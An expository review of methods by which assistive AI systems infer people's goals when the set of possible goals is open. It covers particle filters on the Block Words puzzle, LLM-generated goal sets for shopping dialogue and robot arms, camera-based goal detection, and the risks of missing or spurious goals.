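In the Block Words task, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and has to guess the word they are spelling. Earlier versions gave the observer a list of 5 to 20 words. In this version, the answer could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left 145 to 807 possibilities per puzzle.

The model is a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a small collection of hypotheses, called particles, and reweights them as evidence arrives. After each move, it does the following:

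1. It proposes N new words, usually by completing the tower that the person has just added to. The suggestions come from a simple model of which letters tend to follow which in English.
2. It works out how someone spelling each new word would have acted from the beginning, and gives the word a weight.
3. It multiplies the weight of each older word by the probability of the latest move under that word.
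4. It draws N words from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges any duplicates.

The weight of a new word is:

weight = P(word) × P(moves so far | word) ÷ P(proposing the word)

The division stops words from gaining an advantage just because the model proposes them more often. Suppose "pink" and "think" are equally common and explain the moves equally well, but the model proposes "pink" 40% of the time and "think" 10% of the time. Each proposed "think" then gets four times the weight of each proposed "pink", which makes up for "think" being proposed less often.

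Guesses need checking because a word can fit the letters without explaining the moves. If someone puts an I on top of an N and a K, "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put a T on top of the P, "pink" still fits the tower, but nobody who wanted to spell it would cover the P. The filter lowers the word's weight and soon drops it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked 100 people to type their guesses as the puzzles unfolded. They left out the 175 of 800 sets of responses in which people never changed their guesses or never removed any. They compared the remaining guesses with those of the filter and two simpler methods, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical guesses and 0 for guesses with nothing in common.

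| Method | Similarity to people | Average probability on the true word | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter, 2 particles | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Particle filter, 50 particles | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Guesses without checking, 2 at a time | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| Bayes' rule over every possible word | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.31 |

The filter with two particles was about 90 times as fast as checking every word and at least as accurate. In a separate set of runs, its accuracy was 0.15, level with the full calculation. However, its results varied a lot between runs. The

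 probability it gave the true word had a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.05 for 50 particles. The filter also matched people slightly better than the alternatives did. For comparison, one half of the participants matched the other half at 0.44. The researchers had tuned the models to resemble these same people, so the scores measure how well the approach can fit human guesses, not how well it would predict new ones.

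At any moment, the filter's list is still closed, because the algorithm returns only the words it currently holds and their relative weights. The algorithm also calculates raw weights for the new words, and their average is an estimate of P(behaviour), which is normally lost when the weights are divided by their total. A low average over many particles would suggest that the person isn't spelling any word the generator can produce, though with only two particles the estimate would be very rough.

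### Goals drawn from a conversation

Shoppers often change what they want as they talk. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then say the cake should be vanilla and serve 12, then remember a guest can't eat dairy. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game to cover such cases.

In an ordinary assistance game, the designer specifies the possible goals and the person has one of them throughout. In the open-universe version, the state of the game includes a set of active goals, and the rules give a probability for what that set will be at the next step:

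P(next situation, next set of goals | situation, set of goals, both players' actions)

The reward is the number of active goals the current situation satisfies. Goals can appear, become more specific, or disappear once somebody puts the right item in the basket. An assistant must therefore estimate how many goals the person has and what they are. The model still assumes a space of all possible goals, here anything a sentence can describe. It doesn't specify how to search that space or how much probability to keep for goals nobody has mentioned.

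Ma and colleagues use a language model for the search, in a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). After each round of conversation, the model proposes new or revised sets of goals. It then looks at pairs of sets and judges which is more likely, given what the person has said. A clear winner gets two points for winning and the loser two points for losing. If both sets seem likely, each gets one winning point, and if both seem unlikely, each gets one losing point. Each set's score is:

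score = (winning points + 1) ÷ (winning points + losing points + 2)

The agent acts on a set once its score is at least 0.85 and the uncertainty in the score is small. Until then it can keep asking questions. Three clear wins and no losses give a score of 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875, so a wrong set can qualify by beating three worse ones, much as goal A beat goal B in the five-move example. But the scores of different sets don't have to add up to 1, so the language model can rate every set as unlikely and lower all the scores together. GOOD can therefore reject its whole list, which isn't possible with an ordinary posterior.

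Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on shopping for groceries and on a simulated household robot. They compared it with an agent that read the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. A language model marked the results, and these are the average scores when GPT-4.1-mini ran the agents:

| Agent | Groceries | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps no list of goals | 75.5% | 31.5% |
| GOOD, comparing pairs of goal sets | 80.4% | 66.4% |
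| GOOD, asking directly for the likeliest goals | 84.1% | 54.0% |

People who rated some of the same results also preferred GOOD, but by a smaller margin in the robot task, where they gave the agent without a list 43.8% and the pairwise version 63.5%. GOOD took about 14 minutes per robot task instead of 4. But with o4-mini, a reasoning model, asking directly for the most likely goals did no better on groceries than keeping no list, and took 43 minutes instead of under 4.

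GPT-4o-mini played every shopper in the tests, working from written profiles such as a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. Language models therefore supplied both the wants and the guesses about them. Real people may want things that such models rarely think of, so the tests probably make generating goals look easier than it is. A basket's score also can't show whether the system made a mistake because it never proposed the right goal or because it ranked that goal too low.

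### A changing list for a robot arm

Talking is slow when someone is steering a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot has to update its list of possible goals while the arm is moving. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats each goal, such as "open the oven", as a particle. A language model proposes goals based on a description of the scene and a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected. The system runs several copies of this request in parallel and groups together proposals that mean the same thing.

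To decide when it has enough proposals, the system uses a formula from statistics called the Good–Turing estimator:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once ÷ total number of proposals)

The system stops collecting proposals when coverage reaches 0.95 and, in practice, discards the goals that were proposed only once. Suppose 40 proposals include "open the oven" 20 times, "pick up the sponge" 12 times, "pour the coffee" 6 times, and two other goals once each. Two of the 40 proposals are for goals that came up only once, so coverage is 1 − 2 ÷ 40, or 0.95. The system keeps the three repeated goals, with starting weights of about 53%, 32% and 16%.

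Coverage estimates the chance that the language model's next proposal will repeat an earlier one, not the chance that the person's goal is on the list. A model that always proposed opening the oven would have a coverage of 1 even if the person wanted something else. Taken literally, the formula is also satisfied as soon as the first two proposals match.

The robot then compares the person's joystick movements with what it would do to help with each goal:

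P(movement | goal) is proportional to exp(β × (alignment + 1))

Alignment is 1 if the two movements are in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The robot multiplies each goal's weight by this value and rescales the weights, capping each at 0.95. The person has full control until a goal's weight passes 0.8. After that, the robot contributes 10% of the movement, so the person can easily overrule it.

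Fu and colleagues also keep a test of fit. If the alignment is below 0 for every goal, the robot stops helping, and the mismatch informs the language model's next proposals. The test catches only large mismatches. If three goals lie in evenly spaced directions around the arm, any horizontal movement is within 60 degrees of one of them, so its alignment with that goal is at least 0.5, and the test would never detect a fourth goal on the same table. The test becomes less likely to detect a mismatch as the generator adds goals.

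### What happened when people used it

Twelve people tried the system on a real robot arm in three scenes. They also steered the arm without help and tried two recent alternatives, CASPER and SAPS. CASPER uses a foundation model to infer a single goal, then carries it out automatically. SAPS follows a spoken goal, using a model trained to turn images and instructions into robot actions. In the first two scenes, Fu and colleagues gave their system and CASPER ready-made skills for the relevant tasks, and trained SAPS on those tasks. Their system completed more tasks than either alternative and took less time. It also predicted the goal correctly more often than CASPER.

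In the third scene, the system had no skills at first, so people had to steer the arm through the first attempt themselves. The language model then wrote skills based on what they had done. By the third attempt, all of the tasks succeeded, compared with roughly 67% for SAPS. But people repeated these tasks only with Fu and colleagues' system, and the practice may have improved their performance as well as the robot's.

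The system was no more successful and no faster overall than steering alone, but it reduced the time people spent using the joystick. Eleven of the 12 people preferred it, and the other preferred steering alone. These are good results for a system that starts without a list of goals, though the robot's small share of control meant its wrong guesses did little damage.

### A camera instead of a language model

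Some lists need no imagination. If the task is to pick something up, the possible goals are the objects on the table, and a camera can find them. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, built such a system, called VOSA, with a camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects, and a clustering algorithm divides the points that the camera sees into that many groups. The centre of each group becomes a possible goal. The robot updates the list as people add or remove things, and rates each goal by:

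confidence = 0.3 × agreement with the joystick + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

It takes up to 80% of the control as this confidence rises.

The study with 18 people also tested what happens when a goal is missing from the list. Participants had to steer the robot arm between two objects to grasp a third one behind them. A conventional system used the same formula as VOSA, but its fixed list contained only the two objects in front, so it kept pulling the arm toward them. On a seven-point scale, people rated their frustration at 5.28 with the fixed list, 2.11 with VOSA and 1.61 when steering alone. VOSA was also faster and took less effort than the fixed list (both p < 0.001). Nobody preferred the fixed list, although 38% preferred to have no help.

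The formula contributed to the failure. Right next to a listed object, the distance term is worth almost 0.7 even if the person is steering at right angles to it. VOSA avoided the problem because its camera detected the third object. It still treats its list as complete, so it would presumably behave just as badly if the camera missed something. Belsare and colleagues assume that the detector counts correctly. If it counted two objects when there were three, the clustering would have to merge some of them, and the robot might reach for an empty space between two bottles. They also gave the robot the places where people could put things down, so the camera supplied only half of the list.

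When the fixed list was complete, VOSA did nearly as well as the conventional system, taking about 10% longer. Its approach suits visible goals, but a camera can't detect that someone wants to wipe the table or leave a bottle where it is.

### A vast list fixed in advance

A designer can also try to include every possible goal from the start. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people build houses in a version of Minecraft. A goal is a complete arrangement of blocks in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements. That is too many to check one by one, so a neural network predicts separately what kind of block, if any, belongs in each space. It also predicts what the person will do next, and the assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before choosing one.

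Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on houses it hadn't seen in training. Working with a simulated builder, it placed about 26% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with its help than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When the assistant made the walls too tall and the person removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

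The system can handle a new house because the house combines familiar parts, and the network already has a probability for every part. The list of possible goals is enormous but still closed, since it contains only arrangements of blocks. Someone who wants to build the roof herself has a goal that is not on the list. The assistant would probably finish the roof for her, because it earns the same reward whoever places a block. A bridge is on the list, but a network trained on houses might give it a very low probability. The tests did not check this, because they used houses from the same collection as the training data.

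### Goals that never come up

Generating goals doesn't remove the need for a catch-all, because the generator may not propose the right one in time, or at all. If it proposes a particular goal with probability q each time, the chance that the goal never comes up in N proposals at each of T steps is:

(1 − q)^(N × T)

If the generator proposes a goal 1% of the time and makes two proposals at each of 12 steps, there is a 79% chance that the goal never appears. With 50 proposals per step, that chance falls to 0.2%. If the generator has no chance of proposing the goal, making more proposals doesn't help.

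Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured this failure by including four long or unusual words. For "chump", they chose moves that made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Most people didn't think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, and in most runs the two-particle filter didn't include it until then either. The method that checked every word already gave it a noticeable probability at step 10. An assistant that relied on the filter and began helping at step 10 might have started to build "jump".

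Discarding goals that are proposed only once makes unusual goals even harder to find. A goal with a q of 1% has only about a 6% chance of appearing at least twice in 40 proposals. Fu and colleagues measured how often their robot predicted the right goal, but they counted failures to propose the goal together with cases where the robot proposed it and ranked it too low. Belsare and colleagues measured how much a missing goal harms a system with a fixed list, but did not measure how often VOSA's own list was incomplete.

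### False goals that fit

A generator also produces wrong goals, and some will explain the behaviour well. Suppose each irrelevant goal has a 2% chance of fitting a person's first few moves by chance. The probability that at least one fits is about 10% with five such goals and 64% with 50. Anschel and Keren saw a similar effect when they added irrelevant places to a goal recogniser's list. When a false goal fits, it also prevents a catch-all or a test of fit from detecting that the true goal is missing.

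Block Words included puzzles designed to mislead in this way. In one, the first moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and at step 8 both people and the filter still gave these words a high probability. People tended to keep such guesses longer than a filter with many particles, which kept proposing alternatives. These mistakes were temporary, because the finished tower reveals the word. The robot arms that confused "stay away from me" with "avoid the laptop" had a more lasting problem, because the false goal may fit what the robot sees for as long as it watches. None of the experiments with goal generators isolated that problem.

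### The starting probability of a late arrival

A new goal needs a starting probability, and the methods choose it differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set each word's prior in advance, based on how common the word is, and then use all the earlier moves as evidence for or against it. Fu and colleagues use the goal's share of the language model's proposals. In GOOD, a new set of goals starts with a score of 0.5, and the language model then judges it against the same conversation the goals came from, which risks counting the same evidence twice.

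Whether earlier moves count as evidence for a new goal can make a large difference. In the five-move example, a random-choice catch-all with a prior of 10% ended at 96%, which would be a good time to generate new goals. The generator might then produce goal C, which gives each of the five moves a probability of 0.7 and takes half of the catch-all's prior. If the five moves count as evidence for C, its probability is immediately 99%. If they don't, C starts at 5% and reaches about 90% only after five more moves that fit equally well.

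Counting the earlier moves as evidence for C is reasonable if the generator would have proposed C without them, for instance because it had detected a kettle in the room. It is risky if the generator built C to fit them, as Sterkenburg and de Heide showed with tailored hypotheses. A prior fixed before the first move, like the one in Block Words, limits this risk because a far-fetched goal starts with a low probability, however well it fits the moves. But while word frequencies are easy to look up, there is no comparable table for everything a person might want in a kitchen.

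The experiments don't show which rule is best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues varied their prior and found that raw word frequencies matched people's guesses much worse than a flatter distribution did, but that result is about word games rather than goals added while a system runs. A direct test would give the same new goal different starting probabilities and measure how often the system helped with the wrong goal.
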